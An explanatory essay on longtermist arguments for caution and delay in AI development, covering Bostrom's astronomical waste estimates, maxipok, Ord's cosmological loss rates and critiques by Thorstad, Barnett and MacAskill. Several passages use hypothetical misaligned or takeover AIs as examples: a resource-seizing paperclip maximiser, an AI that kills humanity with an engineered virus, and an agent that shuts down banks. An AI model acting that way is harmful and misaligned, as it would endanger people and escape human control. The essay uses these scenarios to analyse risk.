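# Longtermist arguments for caution and delay in AI development

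## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Longtermist arguments for caution and delay in AI development argue for putting safety before speed and, with further assumptions, for building the most advanced systems later than companies otherwise would. They are based on longtermism, the view that people today should take particular care that the far future goes well. If humanity survives, most of the people who ever live may not have been born yet. Some philosophers infer that a small reduction in the risk of losing that future is worth giving up decades of progress.

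In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that the chance of an advanced civilisation ever arising matters far more than how soon it arises. He supposed that such a civilisation could support enormous numbers of good lives across the reachable universe, so each year of delay would lose a year's worth of those lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. He therefore put safety ahead of speed, and estimated that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. The paper is about technology in general and makes no recommendation about AI.

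The timing of AI has since become a practical question. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On 30 November Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that it had put off the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported; the heads of its rival OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

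### The five premises

Authors set the argument out in different ways, but the case for delay comes down to five premises:

1. The future could contain a vast amount of value.
2. That value counts as much as value in the present.
3. An existential catastrophe, such as human extinction with nothing of worth to follow, would forfeit nearly all of it.
4. Advanced AI carries a risk of existential catastrophe.
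5. Delay or caution lowers that risk by more than it raises other risks.

Premise 1 is mainly empirical. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) note that humanity has over 200,000 years to go if it lasts only as long as a typical mammalian species, and that the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. In their main estimate, they expect at least 10^24 future lives, giving some weight to space settlement and conscious digital minds. They also run their argument on a "restricted" estimate of 10^14, which excludes both possibilities and is still more than ten thousand times the number of people now alive. The premise also includes a moral assumption that these lives count as value only if they are, on the whole, worth living.

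Premise 2 is moral. MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021), in *The moral case for long-term thinking*, state it as the claim that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. But the argument relies on something stronger than this neutrality about dates. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, also assumes that the value of a life does not depend on whether the person already exists or will come into existence only as a result of present choices. Someone could accept neutrality about dates and reject this further assumption. For example, they might think that the pain of a person born in the year 3000 matters exactly as much as pain today, but that nobody suffers a loss if that person is never born.

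The third premise combines an empirical claim about what would follow a catastrophe with a moral claim about how much value the aftermath would lack. Premises 4 and 5 are empirical, though premise 4 also depends partly on that moral claim, since an AI takeover is an existential catastrophe only if the world that follows is a poor one. Greaves and MacAskill reported in 2021 that experts tended to put the probability of existential catastrophe from superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) at 1–10%. They used 0.1% over the coming century as a highly conservative figure. The surveys they cite date from 2018 and earlier, so they are weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

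The first three premises support prioritizing safety over speed when the two conflict. They do not show that AI is dangerous, and someone who thought it harmless could accept all three. The recommendation to delay AI is more specific, and to derive it from these premises one must also assume that AI does carry the risk and that delay reduces risk on balance. The second assumption is easy to overlook because the stakes are so large, but large stakes make any effect of delay matter more, whether good or bad. If delay raised total risk, for example because a less careful developer built the technology first, the same three premises would count just as strongly against it.

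People can also support delay for other reasons. Someone who cares only about people now alive may want AI delayed because it might kill them, and that reason does not depend on the size of the future.

### The basic terms

The *expected value* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred lives has an expected value of ten lives, the same as saving ten for certain. When some outcomes are vastly larger than others, they usually make up most of the sum. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate this with the number of future people. A 50% chance that there will be none only halves the expected number. But if someone who had expected 10 billion people per century for a million years came to give a 1% chance to a trillion per century for 100 million years, the expected number would rise about a hundredfold.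 So premise 1 does not require a vast future to be likely.

According to the *total view*, or totalism, an outcome is better the greater its sum of wellbeing, so adding a good life makes the world better. A world where twenty billion people lead good lives is then twice as good as one where ten billion lead equally good lives. The main alternatives here are person-affecting views, on which our obligations are primarily to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. Bostrom's 2003 paper considers a person-affecting view on which extinction is bad only because it makes past or ongoing lives worse.

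*Strong longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of the most important decisions made today. A strong longtermist advising a government on whether to buy malaria nets or fund research on AI safety would compare the two mainly by their effects more than a century from now. Greaves and MacAskill give the thesis two parts. In the most important decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and every such option brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. Benefits here are as judged at the time of choosing, since nobody can know how things will turn out. On this view, malaria nets do a great deal of good, but the best long-term options have a far higher expected value.

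The total view is a theory about what makes outcomes better. Strong longtermism, which often appears alongside it, is a conclusion about which effects of our choices matter most. Greaves and MacAskill first argue for strong longtermism by assuming the total view for simplicity, then argue that it also holds under several other views of population and risk.

An *existential catastrophe* is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. An *existential risk* is a risk of such an event. Some humans could survive an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) gives the example of an AI that takes power, creates a future of almost no value and keeps some humans alive, much as humans conserve giant pandas. Bostrom's 2013 paper also includes cases in which a civilisation stagnates permanently, reaches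 full technological maturity in a form that is flawed beyond repair, or reaches it in good condition but is later ruined.

Human extinction need not be an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) points out that *Homo sapiens* evolving into another species would be no cause for concern in itself. She extends the point to replacement by AI, which from an impartial point of view need not be a catastrophe, provided the successors have the intelligence and sentience that make humans morally special.

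The definition of existential catastrophe affects how substantive premise 3 is. Bostrom counts every premature extinction of intelligent life as an existential catastrophe, even if some such extinctions would be relatively benign on some theories of value, so under his definition the claim that the loss would be enormous is substantive. Greaves prefers definitions based on the loss of value itself, which make premise 3 nearly true by definition. The dispute then moves to premise 4, where one must show that an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe in this sense.

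A *misaligned AI* pursues goals its makers did not intend. Bostrom's toy example is a superintelligence that aims to maximise the number of paperclips and takes control of the world's resources because having more resources makes almost any goal easier to achieve. AI could also cause a catastrophe without being misaligned. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian ruler who uses perfectly obedient AI to crush all opposition and then hands power to a system with the same aims, so that the regime never ends.

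People often confuse two meanings of "astronomical waste". Bostrom uses it for the value lost while the resources of space go unused, which is a cost of delay, but many writers use it for the cost of extinction. The wiki entry *Astronomical waste* recommends calling the second idea "astronomical stakes". The distinction matters in the debate over AI because the cost of delay is a reason to develop AI faster, while the cost of extinction is a reason for caution.

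### The main authors and critics

Bostrom argued in 2013 that reducing existential risk should dominate whenever people act out of an impersonal concern for humankind. He condensed this into a rule of thumb, *maxipok*: maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead takes the standpoint of existing people and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because those people will die anyway without the new technology. He has not withdrawn the earlier argument. He explains in a note to the online version that he had planned to analyse the impersonal question too, but set it aside for future work "which might never get done".

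Toby Ord, also a philosopher, argues in his book *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, in which the risks from its own technology far exceed those from nature. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have done most to turn concern for the far future into a precise thesis and to show that it depends little on utilitarianism. MacAskill has since moved away from an exclusive focus on catastrophe. With Assadi, he argues that values, institutions and distributions of power may become permanent this century, and that improving them could matter as much as survival. One way they list to improve them is to change when AI with general human-level abilities arrives, giving humanity more time to deliberate, which is a longtermist reason for delay that does not depend on existential risk.

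David Thorstad argues that if existential risk stays high for many centuries, a civilisation that survives one catastrophe will probably soon face another, so preventing the first is worth much less than longtermists suppose. Matthew Barnett accepts impartial concern for the future and uses it to argue against the case for delay. An asteroid would end civilisation, he argues, but misaligned AIs that displaced humanity might continue it and create value, so the usual case for delay rests on an unstated preference for the human species. He allows that a utilitarian case for delay is possible, for instance if the AIs had no conscious experience, but thinks its supporters have seldom made it. Thorstad's objection applies to premise 1 and Barnett's to premises 3 and 4, and neither depends on showing that AI is safe.

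### From caution to a permanent ban

Premise 5 combines quite different measures. The mildest is *caution*, which means spending more on safety through research, testing, and security against theft. A company can do this without slowing down, and the argument for it requires little more than the spending doing some good.

*Differential progress* means trying to develop protective technology before the dangerous technology it protects against, without necessarily slowing overall progress. Anthropic's new waiting period is somewhat similar. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for work on safety and security. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article from Tech Trenches, objects that the company itself draws the line between the two kinds of work. Anyone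 who wants differential progress faces a similar difficulty, because they have to distinguish protective research from research that speeds up the danger.

*Slowing* means that capabilities keep improving, but at a lower rate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explicitly moves from caution to slowing. He writes that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough and that the advance itself must slow so that prevention can keep up. His argument depends on people using the extra time well.

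Amodei (2026) does not go as far as supporting a *temporary pause*, in which some or all of the work stops for a period. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed and China were set on racing, he would want development to resume, but as slowly as the competition allowed. Both men think that AI is dangerous and that its development should slow down, but they disagree about whether other countries would stop and how many years of work safe superintelligence still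 requires. Estimates of the value of the far future cannot settle either question.

Slowing or pausing AI development counts as *delay* only to the extent that it makes advanced AI arrive later than it otherwise would. A pause can be much longer than the delay it causes. Lifland estimates, using a model, that postponing one training run by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

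The longtermist argument does not straightforwardly support a *permanent ban*. Much of the value in premise 1 depends on technology that does not yet exist. If developing that technology requires advanced AI, a ban that nobody could ever lift would forfeit most of the value the argument is meant to protect. Bostrom's 2013 paper lists a stable global regime that blocks further technological change among its possible existential catastrophes. A ban that lasts until researchers know how to build advanced AI safely avoids this objection, provided that somebody can still lift it then.

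## Why a small cut in risk outweighs a long delay

A permanent ban would lose most of the long-run future, while a temporary delay would lose only part of it. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimates how many lives are lost with each second of delay, which makes delay look terrible. He then compares that loss with the loss from never settling the stars at all.

### Counting the lives that delay costs

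Bostrom treats the unused energy of the stars as a loss, and he takes his first estimate of its size from the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Ćirković's *Forecast for the Next Eon* argues that cosmology becomes a practical matter much sooner than people assume if a civilisation wants to make the most of its creative potential. An early version of the paper estimated that at least 10^46 lives are lost for every century that humanity delays settling its own supercluster of galaxies. The estimate depends on the rate at which entropy increases and assumes a civilisation could have put all the lost entropy to productive use. No known technology comes close to doing that, so Bostrom thinks the figure is a poor lower bound and calculates his own.

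He starts from the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs, and takes it to contain about 10^13 stars. With advanced nanotechnology, a planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations per second. A human brain performs roughly 10^17 operations per second or fewer, and Bostrom thinks that simulating enough of its surroundings to give it ordinary experiences would not add much. The number of minds that could run at once is then:

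10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

If each life lasts about a century, a century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay means roughly 3 × 10^28 fewer lives, which Bostrom gives as about 10^29.

This calculation assumes that a simulated brain would be a person whose life has value. For readers who doubt that, Bostrom repeats the calculation with only biological humans. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time, and each second of delay would mean over ten trillion fewer lives.

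Both figures also assume that the lives would be worth living. Bostrom thinks this assumes little, because people commonly think most present lives are worth living, and a civilisation that could settle a supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. But such a civilisation might not choose to provide them, especially if a misaligned AI ran it.

### From a case for speed to a case for safety

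Taken alone, these numbers are a reason to hurry. Bringing settlement forward by one second would add about 10^29 lives, and Bostrom writes that few other philanthropic causes could hope to match that. A company that cancelled a month of safety tests, and so brought settlement forward by a month, would seem to do more good than every charity in history.

But the calculation leaves out the possibility that settlement never happens. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years, or ten million centuries. At 10^38 lives per century, it would contain 10^45 lives. A ten-year delay would prevent 10^37 of them, while an extra percentage point of existential risk would prevent 10^43 in expectation, a million times as many.

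Anyone moved by the first loss should therefore care far more about the second. Bostrom concludes that for standard utilitarians reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". (Utilitarians with a person-affecting view also have to weigh the people who would die of old age during the delay, which gives them a reason for speed that the total view makes negligible.)

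The same calculation with biological humans gives 10^22 lives for the ten-year delay and 10^28 for the percentage point, and the ratio is again a million. The number of stars and the power of the computers affect both figures equally, so they cancel. Ten billion people who stayed on Earth for a billion years would give the same ratio. So the preference for safety over speed requires a long future but not a large population. Population size matters when someone compares the interests of future people with those of people alive now.

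### The exchange rate between delay and risk

Bostrom estimates that cutting risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. He does not show how he reached this figure, but a simple model reproduces it.

Suppose that a successful civilisation produces value at a steady rate for T years, until a fixed end date. If it starts D years late, it loses a fraction D/T of the total. Let p be the chance of success without the delay and q the chance with it, and let V be the value of a future that starts on time. The expected value is p × V without the delay and q × (1 − D/T) × V with it. The delay is therefore worth accepting when:

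q × (1 − D/T) > p

When D is much smaller than T, the proportional gain in the chance of success, (q − p)/p, has to exceed D/T.

Bostrom's figure corresponds to a T of about a billion years, since ten million years is 1% of that. With the same T, a ten-year delay breaks even if it raises the chance of success by one in 100 million, and a fifty-year delay breaks even at one in 20 million. Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately low figure for existential risk from AI this century was 0.1%. If that were the only risk, a ten-year delay that did no other harm would break even by removing just one hundred-thousandth of it.

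Because the gain is proportional, the delay it justifies depends on the starting odds. Raising the chance of success from 98% to 99% is a gain of about 1% and justifies a delay of about ten million years. Raising it from 10% to 11% is a gain of 10% and justifies about 90 million years. A pessimist should therefore accept a longer delay than an optimist for the same number of percentage points. The required gain rises steeply as the delay takes up a large share of T. A delay lasting half of T would have to double the chance of success, which is impossible for anyone who already puts that chance above 50%.

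The model assumes a fixed end date. If a civilisation would last a billion years from whenever it began, a late start would only move the whole period later, and no value would be lost. The model also makes the simplifying assumption that value is produced at a steady rate. If annual output instead grew in proportion to the civilisation's age, a late start would cut off the most productive years, and the loss would be about 2D/T. In either case, a decade's delay would still matter little when T is a billion years.

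A much shorter T does make a difference. On the shortest future that Greaves and MacAskill mention, 200,000 years, a ten-year delay needs a gain of one part in 20,000. That is still small, but it would mean removing about a twentieth of a 0.1% risk, and someone could reasonably doubt that a particular delay would do so. (Discounting the future at a constant yearly rate has much the same effect as shortening T.)

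### How quickly the reachable universe shrinks

A billion years is a round number, but cosmology offers a way to check whether the yearly loss is really so small. As space expands, distant galaxies move permanently out of reach, even for anything travelling at the speed of light. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates how fast this happens. The "affectable universe", Ord's term for everything that people on Earth could still influence, is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. It contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars.

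The radius of the reachable universe, about 16.5 billion light years, shrinks by about one light year each year. Because a sphere's volume depends on the cube of its radius, the volume shrinks each year by about three parts in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. This is a loss of about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second.

Ord nevertheless sees no reason to rush. Ten years of delay would put about 30 galaxies out of reach, while an extra percentage point of risk would mean an expected loss equivalent to 200 million galaxies. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) had already rejected "a grand strategy of haste" because he judged delay by the share of humanity's potential lost each year.

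That share stays small for a very long time. A delay of a million years would put about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and a delay of 50 million years would raise the loss to 1%. The loss becomes substantial only with delays of around a billion years, when it reaches about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which includes the Milky Way, would still be reachable. Slower spacecraft could reach fewer galaxies in the first place, but the percentage lost to delay is much the same at any speed from 2% to 100% of the speed of light.

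Bostrom counts the starlight that goes unused during a delay, while Ord counts the galaxies that move out of reach. These are separate losses, because the stars in Bostrom's calculation are relatively close and will stay within reach for many billions of years. For short delays, the two losses can roughly be added together. Each year of delay loses one part in a billion to unused starlight and one part in 5 billion to receding galaxies, or 1.2 parts in a billion in total. The break-even point for a ten-year delay therefore rises only from 1 × 10^-8 to 1.2 × 10^-8.

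Even this estimate may be too high. Ord points out that stars release less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while dropping matter into a black hole turns 5.7% of its mass into light. For a civilisation that could use this or a similar method, the starlight that escaped before it arrived would be a small loss. It might also do better to save its energy for later. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and in about 500 billion years the universe may be cold enough for the same energy to support a trillion times as much computation as now. Ord treats this as an upper bound, since the hardware might not work in such cold. If even part of the gain were available, most of the value would come late, and the early years would matter less than in the steady-rate model.

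The wiki entry *Astronomical waste* gives a lower rate of loss, one part in 10 billion a year. The reasoning is that the universe has existed for about 10 billion years, so there is no reason to expect natural processes to destroy value much faster. This is a rough prior estimate, which the entry then describes as consistent with observation, so Ord's calculation is better evidence for the number. The difference between the two rates is unimportant for decisions about AI.

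The table compares the four rates, treating the lower bound of 200,000 years as if it were exact.

| Basis for the estimate | Share lost per year | Gain needed for a ten-year delay | Gain needed for a fifty-year delay | Delay justified by a 1% gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of 200,000 years (Greaves and MacAskill) | 1 in 200,000 | 5 × 10^-5 | 2.5 × 10^-4 | 2,000 years |
| Future of a billion years (fits Bostrom's figure) | 1 in 1 billion | 10^-8 | 5 × 10^-8 | 10 million years |
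| Receding galaxies (Ord) | 1 in 5 billion | 2 × 10^-9 | 10^-8 | 50 million years |
| Age of the universe (wiki entry) | 1 in 10 billion | 10^-9 | 5 × 10^-9 | 100 million years |

*The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) supports the size of Ord's sphere. It uses conformal time, a measure that adjusts for the expansion of space so that light always covers the same distance per unit. On this measure, the universe is now 46.20 billion years old and will never pass 62.90 billion. Light leaving Earth today can therefore cover at most 16.7 billion light years, close to Ord's 16.5 billion.

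Both calculations assume that dark energy, which drives the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Ord notes that observations fit this assumption but do not yet rule out the alternatives. If the density rises over time, the expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms. A civilisation would then have much less time, and any delay would use up a larger share of it. If the acceleration ends or turns out to be a measurement error, there may be no limit to the number of galaxies a civilisation could reach. A decade's delay would be a significant loss only if the universe were going to end very soon by cosmic standards.

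### What the exchange rate does not settle

For AI, the chance of success in the formula has to mean the chance of a good future. In his abstract, Bostrom describes safety as the probability that colonisation will eventually occur. That works well enough for asteroids, because one that killed everyone would also prevent colonisation. But a misaligned AI might settle the galaxies and fill them with nothing of value, and counting that as a success would miss the loss of value that the argument is about.

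The exchange rate also applies to improvements other than survival, such as better values or lasting institutions. Ord says a year's delay would be worth it if it improved what civilisation achieved in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion.

The exchange rate between risk and delay gives the value of reducing risk, but it doesn't show that delay reduces risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes two ways in which slowing AI could do net harm. One is a hardware overhang, in which computing power accumulates during the delay and allows capabilities to jump suddenly once development resumes. The other is the risk that builds up from other dangerous technologies in the meantime. The loss from this second risk could easily exceed the astronomical waste. If background existential risk were one in a million per year and T were a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose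 about a thousand times as much expected value through that risk as through unused resources.

Nobody can estimate an AI policy's effect on existential risk to eight decimal places, so in practice the decision depends on whether delay makes a catastrophe more or less likely, and hardly at all on the resources wasted by the delay.

The exchange rate is most useful where the effect on risk is fairly clear. Suppose a company could test a system for six more months before releasing it, without the wait creating any new danger. If T is a billion years, the tests would be worth the delay if they had more than about a one in two billion chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. It is much harder to say whether a government should stop all advanced AI development within its borders for ten years. The loss of cosmic resources would still be negligible, but the effect on risk would depend on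 how rival countries responded, how much computing power accumulated in the meantime, and what researchers learned about safety before development resumed.

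## Maxipok: maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome

Maxipok is a rule of thumb that puts the chance of an acceptable outcome ahead of speed. Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002), a year before he published his estimate of astronomical waste, and restated it almost unchanged in 2013.

### What counts as an OK outcome

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom advises people who act out of impersonal concern for humankind to "maximise the probability of an 'OK outcome'", which he defines as "any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe".

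Maxipok sets a low bar for an OK outcome. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors might have a billion years of civilisation ahead of them. He believed most people would disagree. If the survivors rebuilt and their descendants eventually did about as well as humanity would have done without the war, the war would count as an OK outcome, though about eight billion people would have died.

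An outcome can fail to be OK even if humanity survives. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes. He uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and "technological maturity" to mean having close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that any civilisation could achieve.

### The four classes of existential catastrophe

*Human extinction* means that humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity. In an AI example Bostrom gave in 2002, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Under his later definitions, however, the machine might itself be a surviving part of "humanity", because he counts anything from Earth that can develop language, science, technology and a cumulative culture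 as intelligent life. A clearer case would be an AI that killed everyone with an engineered virus and then stopped working because nobody was left to run the power stations.

*Permanent stagnation* means that humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Civilisation might collapse for good, collapse repeatedly, or level off. For example, a world government might use AI surveillance to defeat every opponent and prevent further technological progress. In 2002 Bostrom thought permanent stagnation much less likely than sudden extinction, but added that it would need a closer look if technological development slowed substantially.

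In a *flawed realisation*, humanity reaches technological maturity but achieves only a small part of the value it could have had, and can't put this right. Bostrom's example is a future in which machines without conscious experience replace people. Such a world could be very rich and capable, but nobody would be there to enjoy it. A small group that controlled the first superintelligence could also cause a flawed realisation by imposing its peculiar values on everyone else. Flawed realisations also include futures that start well but are bound to degenerate, perhaps because competition among AIs gradually eliminates whatever is valuable.

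*Subsequent ruination* happens when humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, but something later permanently destroys those prospects. Bostrom suspects the main danger is a hostile civilisation from elsewhere, so an AI example would be an alien superintelligence that overwhelms a flourishing human civilisation. He sees no need to plan for this now, because all people today can do about it is help humanity reach maturity in good condition, and a mature civilisation would have superintelligent advice on how to protect itself.

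Bostrom defines extinction and stagnation in purely factual terms, but identifying a flawed realisation or a ruined future requires deciding what is valuable. Two people could therefore agree on every probability, both follow maxipok, and still disagree about AI. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that if a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to an advanced civilisation in eighty years' time would be an existential catastrophe, because almost all of them would have died. He left open whether to accept that condition. His 2013 argument for maxipok gives no such priority to people already alive, so on that argument an eighty-year delay would lose very little value.

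### What a tiny reduction in risk is worth

Bostrom also ranks reducing existential risk above ordinary good works such as curing diseases. To support this, he estimates how many future lives an existential catastrophe would prevent. The table converts his figures into lives of about a century and multiplies each total by a reduction in risk of one millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8.

| Who is counted | Main assumptions | Future lives | Expected gain from the reduction |
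|---|---|---|---|
| Biological humans on Earth | A billion people at a time, for a billion years | 10^16 | 10^8 lives |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | One habitable planet per thousand stars, each with a billion people for a billion years | 10^32 | 10^24 lives |
| Digital minds | Each star powers 10^42 operations per second for five billion years | 10^52 | 10^44 lives |

So even if humanity never leaves Earth, the tiny reduction is worth a hundred million lives in expectation. Bostrom then takes the estimate for digital minds, gives it only a 1% chance of being correct, and considers a reduction of one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point, or 10^-20. He values this at a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10^20. His own inputs give a much larger number:

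10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30

The slip makes his claim too modest, so it does no damage to the argument. (He also equates the digital estimate with 10^71 computer operations. At 10^17 operations per second for each brain, that would provide 10^54 seconds of experience, while his estimate is 10^54 years. His assumptions about the stars support the figure in years.)

Bostrom infers that if someone saved a billion lives today, the effect on existential risk, good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves. By that standard, an AI company that cures a major disease should be judged mainly by whether its work makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely. That is a demanding conclusion to draw from such speculative numbers, and Bostrom acknowledges in a note that extremely small probabilities and infinite values raise unresolved problems.

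He also thought the risk was substantial. In 2002 he said it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and in 2013 he reported that people who had studied the question typically estimated 10–20% for this century. These subjective estimates cover all causes, so they are weak evidence about the risk from AI in particular.

### How maxipok differs from similar rules

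Bostrom describes maxipok as "at best" a rule of thumb, because preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral end. A parent does nothing wrong by spending the evening with a sick child, for example. The rule is meant to keep people who are deciding how to benefit humanity as a whole from spending scarce time and money on projects that feel good but achieve little. A commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* argues that it is therefore a mistake to call maxipok false, since any heuristic will sometimes give the wrong answer and should be judged by whether it gives good answers more often than the alternatives people might realistically use.

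The closest alternative is to *maximise expected value*. Suppose that a future after an existential catastrophe is worth nothing, and that an OK future is worth K on average, whatever people do now. If p is the probability of an OK outcome, the expected value is p × K. Because K is fixed, following maxipok by maximising p also maximises expected value.

Maxipok and expected value maximisation can disagree when an action changes how good an OK outcome would be. Imagine that civilisation has a billion years left, and that waiting 500 million years would raise the chance of an OK outcome from 50% to 51%. If losing half the future doesn't count as a catastrophe, maxipok favours waiting, even though it would cut expected value almost in half. Nobody proposes such a delay, but *Beyond Existential Risk* objects that realistic choices about AI can also change how good an OK future is.

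Bostrom accepts that the rule has this limit. *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead, 2013) includes an e-mail in which he says that existential risk is a more useful concept when likely futures are either very good or very bad. If they vary continuously between those extremes, he says, people need "a more complicated calculation". He thinks the principle "maximize expected good" is more likely to be correct, but that a philosopher who retreats to it and stops there has "achieved perfect sterility", because it gives no guidance until someone looks at how the world works.

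*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Existential catastrophe is a possible outcome of every option. Bostrom's example is vacuum decay, a physical process that could have started in a distant galaxy a billion years ago and might destroy the Earth at any moment. Since no choice can exclude this, maximin favours whatever would be best if everyone were about to die. A company following this seemingly cautious rule would therefore cancel its safety tests and pursue immediate enjoyment.

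An alternative to maxipok is to *minimise the risk of extinction*. Greaves considers extinction a useful concept, but says it does not cover every case of interest. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers the rule of maximising the chance that human-originating civilisation survives, and points out that this would not lead anyone to work on AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), because even an AI that killed every human would continue a civilisation that humans had started. Under maxipok, preventing that takeover is a priority if the AI's civilisation would be nearly worthless.

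Maxipok gives a reason to prevent accidents only so far as they make an existential catastrophe more likely, so it doesn't require minimising every risk whatever the trade-offs. For example, if an AI agent shut down a country's banks for a week, it would do serious harm, but the country could recover. People can have other reasons to prevent such accidents. Bostrom suggests that people who become more worried about existential risk might try to worry less about smaller dangers, because governments can use fear to justify aggression and restrictions on civil liberties.

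### Delaying AI and never building it

Someone following maxipok would wait twenty years to build superintelligence if that raised the chance of an OK outcome from 70% to 75%, but would build it now if waiting lowered the chance to 65%.

Never building superintelligence is different, because Bostrom counts a permanent failure to develop technology as an existential catastrophe. But under the 2013 paper's definition, a civilisation can be technologically mature without using a technology, provided it could develop and deploy it quickly and easily if it decided to. So people who knew how to build superintelligence and chose not to would not have stagnated on that account, though they might have if they could never acquire the knowledge or never lift a ban on using it.

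Bostrom compares humanity's position to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket on the launch pad or in space can stay as it is for a long time, but one hovering in mid-air will eventually run out of fuel and crash. He concludes that humanity should look for a path that leads to lasting safety, even if some stages along it are less sustainable than standing still. This could be an argument against an AI pause that only keeps things as they are.

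Bostrom says, though, the shortest path may not be the best, since some technologies might doom any civilisation that acquires them before it has enough insight and global coordination. Engineers can calculate how fast a rocket should burn its fuel, but he admits nobody knows the equivalent answer for existential risk.

### Differential technological development

The main technology policy that Bostrom proposed in 2002 was *differential technological development*: slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential. A ban would be particularly hard to enforce if the technology needed no rare materials or large factories, and for some technologies a single violation could be fatal. But governments and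 researchers could still influence how quickly technologies arrived, and possibly in what order. (His doubts about bans apply less to AI systems that developers can train only in huge data centres, since inspectors could find those.)

In biotechnology, for example, Bostrom wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Research that helped attackers and defenders equally would be neutral for security, unless responsible countries did it and increased their lead over potential enemies. For AI, the policy would favour research on detecting a model's hidden goals over research that only made the model more capable.

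Bostrom himself used maxipok to argue for developing superintelligence early. He thought a superintelligence could advise governments and shorten the dangerous period between the invention of destructive self-replicating nanobots and the deployment of defences against them. Developing nanotechnology first, he thought, would do little to make superintelligence safer. He recognised that superintelligence had dangers of its own, but said people would have to face them "at some point no matter what".

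That is a good reason for speed if superintelligence is about equally dangerous whenever it arrives. But if another ten years of safety research would make it much less dangerous, that research is the protective technology. Differential technological development then favours finishing the research before anyone builds superintelligence, unless other risks would grow in the meantime by more than the research reduces this one.

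## Whether avoiding catastrophe is nearly all that matters for the long run

Following maxipok is equivalent to maximising expected value only if nothing people do now changes how good a surviving future would be. Nick Beckstead questioned this assumption in 2013. He distinguished speeding up development from changing its direction, which he called a trajectory change. Edison mostly sped up development, because someone else would have invented the light bulb a little later. The drafters of the US Constitution caused a trajectory change, since the document could easily have been different and its rules make it hard to amend. Bostrom's argument shows that safety matters much more than speed, but Beckstead pointed out that it doesn't show that safety matters more than other lasting trajectory changes.

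In *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026), MacAskill and Assadi use this doubt to argue against maxipok. They accept that the far future matters most, but say that people can improve it in important ways without making catastrophe less likely.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi compare an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which someone wastes the time or money they could have used. P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. If a catastrophe has a value of zero, the benefit of the action is:

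(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The part before the plus sign is the action's *existential impact*, the value it adds by changing the chance of catastrophe. The rest is its *trajectory impact*, the value it adds by making the future better or worse if catastrophe is avoided.

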